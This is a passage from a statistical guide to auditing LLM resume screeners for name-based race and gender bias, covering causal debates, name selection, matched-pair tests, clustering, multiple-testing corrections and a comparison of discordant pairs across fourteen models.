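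Some statisticians deny that race can be the cause in an experiment. Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, who helped develop the standard statistical theory of causal effects, summed up their view as "No causation without manipulation". In their view, a treatment has to be something an experimenter could, at least in principle, give to a person or withhold, and race is not. Race is also present from birth, so a person's education, manner and work history all come after it. An analyst who holds those things fixed removes part of the effect of race.

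Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, respond by studying perceived traits instead of actual ones. The subject of the experiment is then the decision-maker, and the treatment is the applicant's race as the decision-maker perceives it. The treatment begins when the decision-maker learns about the applicant's race. The applicant's schooling and earlier jobs come before that, so the analyst can hold them fixed. A name swap has this structure, with an LLM as the decision-maker.

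Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this solution assumes the perceived category has one clear meaning, which is the same for every decision-maker and does not depend on how they came to perceive it. The solution also leaves out any effect race had on the applicant's life before the decision. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

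Name-change tests are in some ways easier to run on an LLM than on a human employer, because the same model can score both versions of a resume. But nobody can directly observe what the model infers from the name. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, whom Kohler-Hausmann quotes, say that in experiments on people the treatment is really a signal about race, because researchers control the signal but not how people perceive it.

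Gaebler and colleagues checked their signals by asking the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers intended. A few weaker models sometimes refused or gave unusable answers. The check shows that most of the models could recognise the signals, but not that they used them when scoring.

Kohler-Hausmann has a more basic objection, which would remain even if experimenters could change a person's race. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and immigration law, and they affect how people interpret almost everything else about a person. If so, no one can change a person's race and keep everything else about them the same. In Kohler-Hausmann's parallel example about sex, a man and a woman with identical resumes apply for a job wearing identical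 skirts. They differ in more than sex, because a skirt means something different on each of them.

Another example is an employer who rejects applicants for having freckles. The freckles cause the rejection just as race might, but most people would call this an odd personal dislike and not a wrong comparable to racial discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that a difference in outcomes cannot by itself show discrimination. Showing discrimination also requires explaining what the category means in a society and why acting on it is wrong.

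Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024) that focusing on perception does not remove the difficulty, because a decision-maker's perception of race is often bound up with their perception of other features relevant to the decision. They also question the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, the US legal term for intentional discrimination.

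Kohler-Hausmann still accepts name tests as evidence of discrimination. When researchers find that employers favour one set of names, most people accept this as evidence of discrimination because they already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment. Kohler-Hausmann holds that the evidence gets its force from that moral belief, not from having isolated race.

An auditor of a hiring model can largely avoid the dispute over whether race is a separable cause by reporting that a different name altered the score. They do have to take a position if they call that result discrimination or the effect of race.

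### How testers choose names

One rule for building a name group is to accept a name only if at least 90% of the people who have it belong to the group. This is stricter than requiring the name to be much more common in one group than in another. Suppose a region has 100,000 White and 20,000 Black residents, and 100 of the White residents and 200 of the Black residents share a name. The name is ten times as common among Black residents, but only 200 of the 300 people who have it, or 67%, are Black, so it does not meet the 90% threshold.

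The percentage depends on the records the tester uses, and a name that passes in one country or decade may fail in another. The percentage also describes the people who have the name, not what a reader infers from it. Testers therefore need to check perception separately, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with a street survey and Gaebler and colleagues did by asking their models questions.

Strict rules for choosing names favor unusual names that give a clear signal, and they exclude the many applicants whose names are ambiguous. Giving every name on a list an equal chance of selection can also produce a sample of mostly rare names. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of 100 years of Israeli population records in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of people but made up less than 3% of all names. Weighting names by their number of bearers would better represent real applicants.

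Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used full names so that a first name typical of one Asian ethnicity would not appear with a surname typical of another (supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*). They took a random sample of 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from the name. For each of eight combinations of race and gender, they kept the 20 names with the highest predicted probability. These names are the sample's clearest signals of race and gender, so the results may not hold for more typical names.

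Changing a name cannot test every protected attribute. Gaebler and colleagues left out non-binary applicants partly because a name alone rarely signals a non-binary identity. Few names, if any, would indicate that an applicant has a disability.

Testers need many names per group because a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to race or gender, such as a famous person who shares it. Suppose these individual effects vary around the group average with a standard deviation of σ. With k names in each of two groups, they alone create a random gap between the group averages with a standard deviation of

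σ√(2/k).

If scores vary among names in the same group with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on a five-point scale, the choice of names gives the difference between two groups a standard error of about 0.14 points with one name per group and 0.03 points with 20. Testing more resumes with the same names does not reduce this error. With one name per group, the effects of individual names could easily hide a group difference of 0.1 points, the size Gaebler and colleagues designed their study to detect, or create the appearance of one.

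They also reanalysed their results with a separate effect for each name. These effects were small and the estimated differences between groups hardly changed, so it is unlikely that a few odd names produced the findings. The reanalysis would not detect a signal of class or rarity shared by a whole group of names. It also averaged each name's effect across many applications, so a name with an average effect near zero could still have raised some applicants' scores and lowered others'.

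## Matched comparisons and the statistics computed from them

Differences between resumes affect scores much more than names do. On a ten-point scale, a strong application may beat a weak one by several points, while the average effect of a name is often a tenth of a point or less. A tester who put White names on one group of resumes and Black names on another would have to detect that small effect among the large differences between applicants. Matched sets avoid this problem by comparing scores for the same resume under different names.

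### Why matching makes small effects visible

Write the score of resume i under name j as

Y(i, j) = q(i) + t(j) + e(i, j).

Here q(i) is the quality of the resume as the model judges it, t(j) is the effect of the name, and e(i, j) is a residual that covers everything else, including random variation between runs. Subtracting the score under name B from the score under name A gives

Y(i, A) − Y(i, B) = t(A) − t(B) + e(i, A) − e(i, B).

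Resume quality appears in both scores, so it cancels out.

Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the residual has one of 0.3 points, and each name group has 1,000 scores. The standard error of the gap between the groups, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value, depends on whether the groups share the same resumes:

- Different resumes: √(2 × (1.5² + 0.3²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.068
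- Same resumes: √(2 × 0.3² / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

A gap of 0.05 points is less than one standard error in the unmatched test. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.18, which is no evidence of a gap. In the matched test, the same gap is nearly four standard errors, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.08. The unmatched test would need 26,000 resumes per group to be as precise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general rule for comparing two models on the same test questions, which also applies to comparing two names on the same resumes. Pairing helps more when the two sets of scores correlate more closely, and if they are equally variable, it cuts the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation, which is 96% in the example above. Scores from two different models correlate less closely because the models differ more in which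 questions are hard for them, so pairing alone helps less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers halves the standard error on a set of 164 programming problems.

A real audit shows a similar gain. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rate 12 job applications from 1 to 5, with each application shown under 40 names. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and each race had 600 of them. If every rating had come from a different application, the standard error of the gap between two races would have been about 0.076 points. Because the same applications were rated under every name, it was 0.023.

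Matching also prevents false results that a larger sample would only make look more certain. In a side test of whether the wording of the prompt mattered, Vohra and Ravikiran used a schedule that gave each application only some of the names, and the applications that carried Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original wording, they averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for applications with White names. Under one new wording, the averages were 3.01 and 3.43, which on their own would have suggested that rewording the prompt had created a large penalty. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on shared applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06.

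### What matching does not remove

The cancellation works because each name has the same effect on every resume in the equation. If the effect varies, the equation needs another term, g(i, j), for the interaction between name and content, and subtraction leaves g(i, A) − g(i, B) in the result. A tester needs repeated runs of the same version to separate this interaction from the residual.

Unrealistic resumes are a problem for the same reason. In *Bias in the Tails*, a study of resume summaries, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built resumes from standard descriptions of job tasks. They acknowledge that some of the careers may be implausible but argue that comparing matched versions should reduce the effect. Matching does remove the effect on the overall level of the scores, but a name still may not matter as much on an artificial resume as on a real one, which may leave more ambiguity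 for the model to resolve.

A matched result also applies only to resumes like those in the test. If every resume is excellent and scores 5 out of 5, no name can raise its score, and a modest penalty may disappear when the model rounds to a whole number. When Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their 12 applications in turn, no main estimate moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. This rules out a single odd application as the source of the findings, but it can't show how the models would treat applications unlike those 12.

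Finally, the versions may not be as closely matched as intended. A program that replaces a name leaves the other words alone, but an LLM asked to rewrite a resume for a different identity may also change the qualifications. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, used LLMs in this way to add signals of gender, age, disability and other traits. They propose checking for accidental changes by measuring how far each variant's matching score moves from that of the original. But they also use this score to measure bias, so a change in it can't show whether the system penalized a trait such as disability or the LLM accidentally removed qualifications. Comparing the two texts directly would avoid this problem.

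### Measures inside a matched set

An instance-level measure describes one matched set before any averaging. Suppose an LLM evaluator scores the same resume under eight names on a scale of 1 to 10, and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 6.

| Race and gender the name signals | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 6 | Yes |
| White woman | 7 | Yes |
| Black man | 6 | Yes |
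| Black woman | 6 | Yes |
| Hispanic man | 5 | No |
| Hispanic woman | 6 | Yes |
| Asian man | 5 | No |
| Asian woman | 6 | Yes |

The **signed difference** between two names is one score minus the other. For the White woman's name and the Asian man's name, it is 7 − 5 = +2. The sign shows which name scored higher, but differences in opposite directions cancel when a tester averages them. The **absolute difference** drops the sign, which prevents this cancellation. It averages 0.68 points over all pairs of names in this set.

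The **score range** is the highest score minus the lowest, here 2 points. **Any disagreement** records only whether the eight scores differ at all, and here they do. Some audits also count the sets with a range of at least 2, because a one-point difference may come from rounding.

A discordant pair is two versions that receive opposite decisions. Eight names form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If k versions score at or above the cutoff, each of those k forms a discordant pair with each of the 8 − k below it, so the **flip rate** is

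k(8 − k) / 28.

Here k = 6 and the flip rate is 12/28, or 43%. The rate is zero when all eight versions pass or all fail, 25% when one version differs from the other seven, and 57%, its maximum, when four pass and four fail. It also depends heavily on the cutoff. With the same scores, a cutoff of 5 gives a flip rate of zero and a cutoff of 7 gives 25%.

The score range does not depend on a cutoff, but it tends to grow with the number of names. If names have no effect and scores vary only by a normally distributed residual with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two versions will differ by 0.34 points on average, while eight versions will have an average range of 0.85. An audit with more names can therefore report larger ranges for a model that is no more sensitive to names. Absolute differences, ranges and flip rates can't fall below zero, so random variation alone makes their averages positive.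 Testers need to compare them with the same statistics from reruns of an unchanged resume.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applies similar measures to LLMs that grade customer service calls. Its counterfactual flip rate is the share of pairs of transcript versions that receive opposite yes/no judgments, averaged over all transcripts. Its mean absolute score difference is the average size of the gap between the two versions' numerical scores. Across 18 models and 3,000 real transcripts, the flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. The 13 kinds of change tested included the agent's politeness and past ratings as well as names, so these rates don't measure the effect of names alone.

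The term "flip rate" can mean something else when a system ranks candidates. Yashwant and colleagues count a candidate as flipped if a change of identity moves them into or out of the top ten. But they rank candidates only against others with the same variant, so if the system took a full point from everyone with a particular signal, no ranks would change and the flip rate would be zero. Their measure of signed score differences would show the penalty.

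### McNemar's test for two names

McNemar's test applies when each resume has two versions and each version gets a yes or a no. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the version with name A passes, and c the number in which only the version with name B passes. For N resumes, the gap between the two selection rates is (b − c)/N, and pairs with matching decisions contribute nothing to it.

If neither name has an advantage, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how surprising the actual split would be after b + c tosses:

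z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose 1,000 resumes are each scored under two names. Both versions pass in 460 pairs, both fail in 480, only the first name passes in 40 (b), and only the second passes in 20 (c). The selection rates are 50% and 48%. McNemar's test gives z = 20/√60 = 2.58 and a p-value of about 0.01, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time if neither name had an advantage. A test that ignored the matching and compared 500 passes in 1,000 with 480 in 1,000 would give a p-value of about 0.37.

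The test detects only an imbalance between b and c. If changing the name reversed 600 decisions, 300 in each direction, z would be zero.

The test has several versions. The common "continuity-corrected" version subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before dividing, and the "exact" version adds up coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact and continuity-corrected versions raised one only about 2% of the time on average, so they also miss real effects too often, and Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. The false alarm rate of the plain formula above slightly exceeded 5% in some scenarios but never exceeded 5.4%.

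They recommend the mid-p version as a compromise for small samples. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. With eight discordant pairs that split seven to one, the exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070. The probability of that split in that direction is 8/256 = 0.031, so the mid-p value is 0.039. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level under the mid-p version but not under the exact version. The choice of version matters much less in a large audit. Gao and colleagues used the continuity correction, but it barely changed their results because they had hundreds or thousands of discordant pairs per model.

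### Comparing several name groups at once

Permutation tests extend the same reasoning to any number of names and to numerical scores. If names have no effect, the eight scores in a matched set could equally well have landed on the eight names in any other order. A tester can use this as follows:

1. Calculate a statistic from the real data, such as the variance of the eight name groups' average scores.
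2. Shuffle the name labels at random within each matched set and calculate the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, say, 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The labels must be shuffled only within their matched set, because shuffling them across resumes would bring back the differences in quality that matching removed. With only two names, this amounts to randomly flipping the sign of each resume's score difference.

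This kind of shuffle cannot test the score range or the flip rate. Neither depends on which name received which score, so every shuffle gives the same value as the real data. Testing whether names increase these measures requires comparing them with values from repeated runs under one name.

The Friedman test works with ranks. The tester ranks the scores within each matched set, from 1 for the lowest to 8 for the highest, and gives tied scores the average of the ranks they share. In the worked set, the two scores of 5 each get rank 1.5, the five scores of 6 each get rank 5, and the 7 gets rank 8. Let R(j) be the sum of name group j's ranks over n matched sets, with m names in each. Without ties, the statistic is

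12 / (n m (m + 1)) × Σ R(j)² − 3n(m + 1),

and the tester compares it with a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. LLM evaluators that give whole-number scores produce many ties, which call for a corrected formula. The model behind the test, as the software guide *Friedman Rank Sum Test* sets it out, assumes no interaction between the groups and the blocks, which here are the names and the resumes. If a name helps some resumes and hurts others, its ranks can average out and the test may find nothing.

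The Kruskal–Wallis test resembles the Friedman test, but it ranks all the scores together and treats them as if each came from a different resume. Suppose ten resumes range widely in quality, and name B always scores exactly 0.1 points higher than name A. B ranks above A in every pair, so the Friedman statistic is 10, with a p-value of 0.002. In a single list of all 20 scores, A takes the odd ranks and B the even ones, so the two groups look almost the same. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic is only 0.14, with a p-value of 0.71, because the test compares the consistent name effect with the much larger differences between resumes.

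Nghiem and colleagues compared average scores between their eight name groups using Kruskal–Wallis tests, which treat the groups as independent. Where they found no significant difference, they might have found one with a Friedman test, which uses the matching. Standard fairness toolkits can lead auditors into the same mistake. Yashwant and colleagues point out that these toolkits are designed for one record per person, and that forcing matched data into this format loses the advantage of pairing.

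### Counting independent observations

Eight names give 28 pairs, but all the pairs come from the same eight scores, so they are not independent evidence. The seven differences between one name's score and the others determine the remaining 21 by subtraction. One unusual score also affects seven pairs. If seven versions of a resume pass and one fails because of a random error, that single error produces seven discordant pairs.

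Treating the pairs as independent makes results look much more precise than they are. Suppose that the decisions split four against four in 200 of 1,000 matched sets and all agree in the other 800. The average flip rate is 11.4%. Treating the 28,000 pairs as independent observations gives a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Using one flip rate per set, for 1,000 observations, gives 0.72 points, nearly four times as large. Nghiem and colleagues therefore run their tests on matched sets and use the pairs only to calculate each set's range or flip rate.

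Matched sets may also be related to each other, as when several share a job posting or one resume appears with several postings. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages, but 0.44 without doing so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

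A cluster bootstrap accounts for similarity among pairs from the same cluster by resampling whole clusters. Gao and colleagues made four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 job postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random with replacement, kept all four pairs each time a posting was drawn, and recalculated the racial gap. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points, the interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43. Allowing for clusters did not overturn any of their main findings, but it could have a larger effect in a study with more pairs per posting or greater similarity among them.

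Testers who use bootstrapping should resample the largest unit that the observations share. If each resume appears with three postings, they should resample resumes and keep all three postings together. If resumes also share postings, they need a method that accounts for both kinds of sharing. Bootstrapping works poorly with very few units, such as 12 applications, because the resamples can't include kinds of application that were missing from the original test.

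### Correcting for many tests

An audit that compares every pair among eight name groups makes 28 comparisons. If no name had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 76%. The tests are not independent because they share names, so the true chance is somewhat different, but a single significant pair is still weak evidence. The number of tests multiplies when auditors also try several models, cutoffs and measures.

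The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so they required a p-value below 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Two small racial gaps missed this threshold, those of Grok 4.1 Fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.041).

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding, which makes it strict when there are many tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those an audit reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. For p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.200, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.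 Under Bonferroni, only the first would be.

Neither method helps if auditors run many tests and report only the results they like. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting data and planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Taken alone, that result would be barely significant, but none of the 36 comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

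A result can also remain statistically significant after correction but be too small to matter. Yashwant and colleagues ran 90 evaluations and found one variant whose average score had clearly shifted (corrected p = 0.003). The shift was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the tolerance of 0.02 they had set.

A non-significant result does not establish that names have no average effect, since the test may have been too small to detect one. To address this, auditors can state in advance the largest gap they would tolerate and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran set a margin of 0.090 rating points, the size of a gap reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Their data limited the average gap between Black and White names in hiring to at most 0.084 points, just inside the margin.

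## How group-level measures can miss changes in individual scores

An audit can rule out a large average gap between name groups without showing how often changing the name changes an applicant's result. Average gaps measure directional bias, which favours one name group overall, but they can't detect symmetric instability, in which scores change with the name but no group gains or loses on average.

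### Eight resumes under eight names

Suppose an LLM scores eight resumes, each under eight names, one from each of eight name groups. It gives every version a 6, except that resume 1 gets a 4 under the name from group 1, resume 2 gets a 4 under the name from group 2, and so on.

| Resume | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 | Group 7 | Group 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
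| 1 | **4** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | **4** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | **4** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **4** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **4** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **4** | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **4** | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **4** |
| Average | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

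With a cutoff of 6, seven of the eight resumes pass under each group's name. Every selection rate is 87.5%, so the impact ratio is exactly 1. The significance tests also show no difference between groups. For any two names, one resume passes only under the first and one passes only under the second, so McNemar's statistic is zero. Every group has the same rank sum, 36, so the Friedman statistic is zero too. An audit of 8,000 resumes with the same pattern would also find no gap, with a narrower confidence interval.

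The instance-level measures, by contrast, show a score range of 2 points and a flip rate of 7/28, or 25%, for every resume. Every applicant would lose the interview under one of the eight names. The example is artificial because the low scores are divided exactly evenly across the groups, but Nghiem and colleagues looked for a less even version of this pattern in real models.

Group-level measures can miss changes in individual decisions even when a test compares only two names. In McNemar's test, b counts the resumes selected only under the first name, and c counts those selected only under the second. With N resumes, the gap between the selection rates is (b − c)/N, while the share of resumes whose decision changes is (b + c)/N. If b and c are equal, the gap is zero no matter how many decisions change.

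The share of decisions that change with the name can't be smaller than the gap between the two selection rates, so a gap of 3 percentage points means that at least 3% of decisions changed. The gap is much less informative about the largest possible share. If both selection rates are 50%, either no decisions or all of them could have changed. Very high or very low selection rates leave less room for changes. If 91% of resumes pass under each name, only 9% fail under each, so at most 18% of decisions can differ. Kusner and colleagues rejected equal average effects as a fairness criterion because individual effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

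### Fourteen models and their discordant pairs

Gao and colleagues published b and c for every model they tested, so their audit shows how much average gaps and changed decisions can differ. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and White names, and gave 13 of those models 48,048 pairs with men's and women's names.

The table lists the models by the share of racial pairs in which the two decisions differed. A positive race gap means the model favoured White names, and a positive gender gap means it favoured men. Both gaps are in percentage points.

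| Model | Only White name passed (b) | Only Black name passed (c) | Discordant pairs | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
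| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 881 | 6.9% | −0.40 | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | 3.7% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
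| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.18 |

The gender gaps changed between model generations much as the racial gaps did. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured White names or men. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test significantly favoured women.

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap of any model, at 3.01 points, which corresponds to a difference of 723 pairs between its two counts. But the counts add up to 3,643, so the decision differed in 15% of pairs, five times as many as the gap alone would require.

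GPT-5.4-mini had almost no racial gap, yet its decisions differed in 1,775 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, or 7.4%. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had a much larger average gap, but its decisions differed in only 5.8% of pairs. Gemma-4-31B had a statistically significant gap but the fewest pairs with different decisions of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's differences came closest to canceling out in the gender test, where it passed only the man in 1,873 pairs and only the woman in 1,886. Its gap was 0.03 percentage points, though its decisions differed in 7.8% of pairs.

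GPT-oss-120b appears to be an extreme case. It passed only 13% of profiles in the racial test, so, judging by the counts, nearly half of those it passed under one name failed under the other. But it passed 45% in the gender test, which used the same kind of profile. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

None of these shares measures the effect of race alone. Each pair compares two particular names, so other differences between the names may have affected the answers. The researchers also did not report running any profile twice. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but commercial models' answers can still vary at that setting. If a model randomly departed from its usual answer 4% of the time, its answers would differ in 2 × 0.04 × 0.96,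 or 7.7%, of pairs even if names had no effect, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini's 7.4%. But random errors would fall about equally on both names, so they can't explain an imbalance as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 953 to 443.

Group-level measures did detect one large effect. Claude 3 Haiku passed 25% of profiles in the gender test and favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, so it passed roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. Its impact ratio was about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Every model met the four-fifths rule for race, and the lowest ratio was about 0.93, for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most discordant pairs.

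### Whether newer models have reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, in which developers shape how a model responds, caused the change between generations. In their account, this training first moved models from a pro-White pattern in the original training text to favouring Black names, and then towards neutrality. Their data include only one model from 2023, so they can't separate the effect of its age from anything else unusual about it.

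Gaebler and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that even this older model rated women and minority candidates higher, which is evidence against a simple change between model generations. In their study, GPT-3.5 rated full applications rather than giving yes/no answers on short profiles, so the direction of a gap may depend on the task as much as on the model's release date.

Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tended to favour women, which they interpret as a sign of a common cause in training. The correlation between the published race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models. It falls slightly below zero without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the pattern depends entirely on that model.

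### Average gaps in other tests

Other studies of LLMs have also found modest average gaps. Those that Gaebler and colleagues found lay between about −0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcript or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. To test whether the model was responding to the racially diverse Texas district where the jobs were, they replaced it with a mostly White district in West Virginia and again found similar gaps.

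These checks make it unlikely that an accident of wording produced the average shift, but they do not show how the changes were distributed across applicants. An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that every applicant's rating moved by that amount, or that one applicant in ten gained a full standard deviation and the rest stayed the same.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between two people in 24 situations, including promotions, mortgage applications and layoffs. The models saw a document about each person, such as a manager's evaluation, and a label giving the person's name and gender. Rozado presented each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. When being chosen was desirable, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. This fell to 54.1% when the labels gave only names. When being chosen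 was undesirable, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time.

The 56.4% depends only on the difference b − c. A model that judges only the documents picks the same document after the gender labels are swapped, so it picks the woman once and the man once. Any departure from 50% must come from pairs in which the model picked the woman both times or the man both times. An excess of 6.4 points means that pairs in which it picked the woman twice outnumbered those in which it picked the man twice by 12.8% of all document pairs. The gender labels therefore changed the model's choice in at least 12.8% of pairs, but the number of further changes that went in opposite directions and canceled out cannot be determined from the average.

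Ethnicity made very little difference in Rozado's tests. Models chose White candidates slightly less often when a label stated each person's ethnicity, and the difference disappeared when only the names remained. The order of the candidates mattered more than ethnicity or gender. In the gender test with desirable outcomes, models picked the person listed first 57.2% of the time. Men and women appeared first equally often, so this preference cancelled out in the gender comparison, but it could still decide an individual case.

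Rozado used documents written by other LLMs, and most of the situations did not involve hiring. The results are therefore better evidence about how models choose between people in general than about how they screen resumes.

### Ranking candidates together or scoring them separately

The size of an average gap also depends on whether the model assesses candidates one at a time or compares them. Rozado reports that in an earlier study, models favoured women when they compared two resumes but treated men and women almost equally when they assessed each resume separately.

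In *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues found a similar difference. They put names signalling White men, White women, Black men and Black women on identical resumes and tested four models: GPT, Llama, Qwen and Phi. When the models ranked the four versions together, White women's names came first in 40% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and Black men's names came last in 34.7%. When the models scored each version separately, the groups differed by less than 1 point out of 100, and no difference was statistically significant. The ranking pattern persisted across eight versions of the prompt but not across models, since GPT ranked Black men's names above White women's.

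A very small preference can produce both results. Suppose the model's opinion of a resume varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and one name adds 0.05 points. An audit of separate scores would need a large sample to detect so small a difference. If the model must choose between two otherwise identical resumes and picks whichever it rates higher at that moment, the favoured name wins with probability

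Φ(0.05 / (0.3 × √2)) ≈ 55%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The twentieth of a point has become a gap of about 9 percentage points in selection rates. If the resumes also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the favoured name wins only about 51% of the time.

Ranking identical resumes therefore shows how a model breaks ties, and it exaggerates how much names matter in a typical pool of applicants. Ties do matter near the cutoff for a shortlist. An employer could let the model decline to choose, but Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably decline when two candidates are equally qualified.

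*FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark for racial and gender bias, uses both formats. To avoid identical resumes, its ranking test uses sets of five, each based on a different original and signalling a different race, or pairs signalling different genders. It repeats the ranking many times and reports the average rank of each racial or gender group. This is closer to a real shortlist, but high and low ranks can still cancel out in the average. Among five candidates, a group that alternates between first and last place has the same average rank as one that always comes third.

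Separate scoring has the opposite weakness, since a test can show equal results just because the scores or decisions barely vary. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether resumes still revealed ethnicity and affected the outcome after names and other identifying fields were removed. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so their impact ratios were all 1 regardless of what they inferred about the applicants. Scores were so close together that any ethnic difference common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100. When models chose between pairs of candidates instead, the results depended heavily on the order of the resumes and on whether the model had to choose.

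### When group-level measures do detect changes

Group averages reveal bias well when a trait moves most scores in a group in the same direction. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives an example from Adult, a widely used dataset that does not contain resumes. Information linked to sex raised the scores of the favoured sex by 7.49 points on average and lowered those of the other by 7.95. The impact ratio for sex was 0.078, so a group-level measure was enough to reveal the problem. The study treats this agreement between individual shifts and the group gap as a check on its method. But the agreement can't show that the individual shifts are accurate, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

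Comparing selection rates can also reveal instability that affects one group more than another, even if the average scores are equal. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 for both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 under names from group A and 1.5 under names from group B.

| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.7% | 90.9% | 0.93 |
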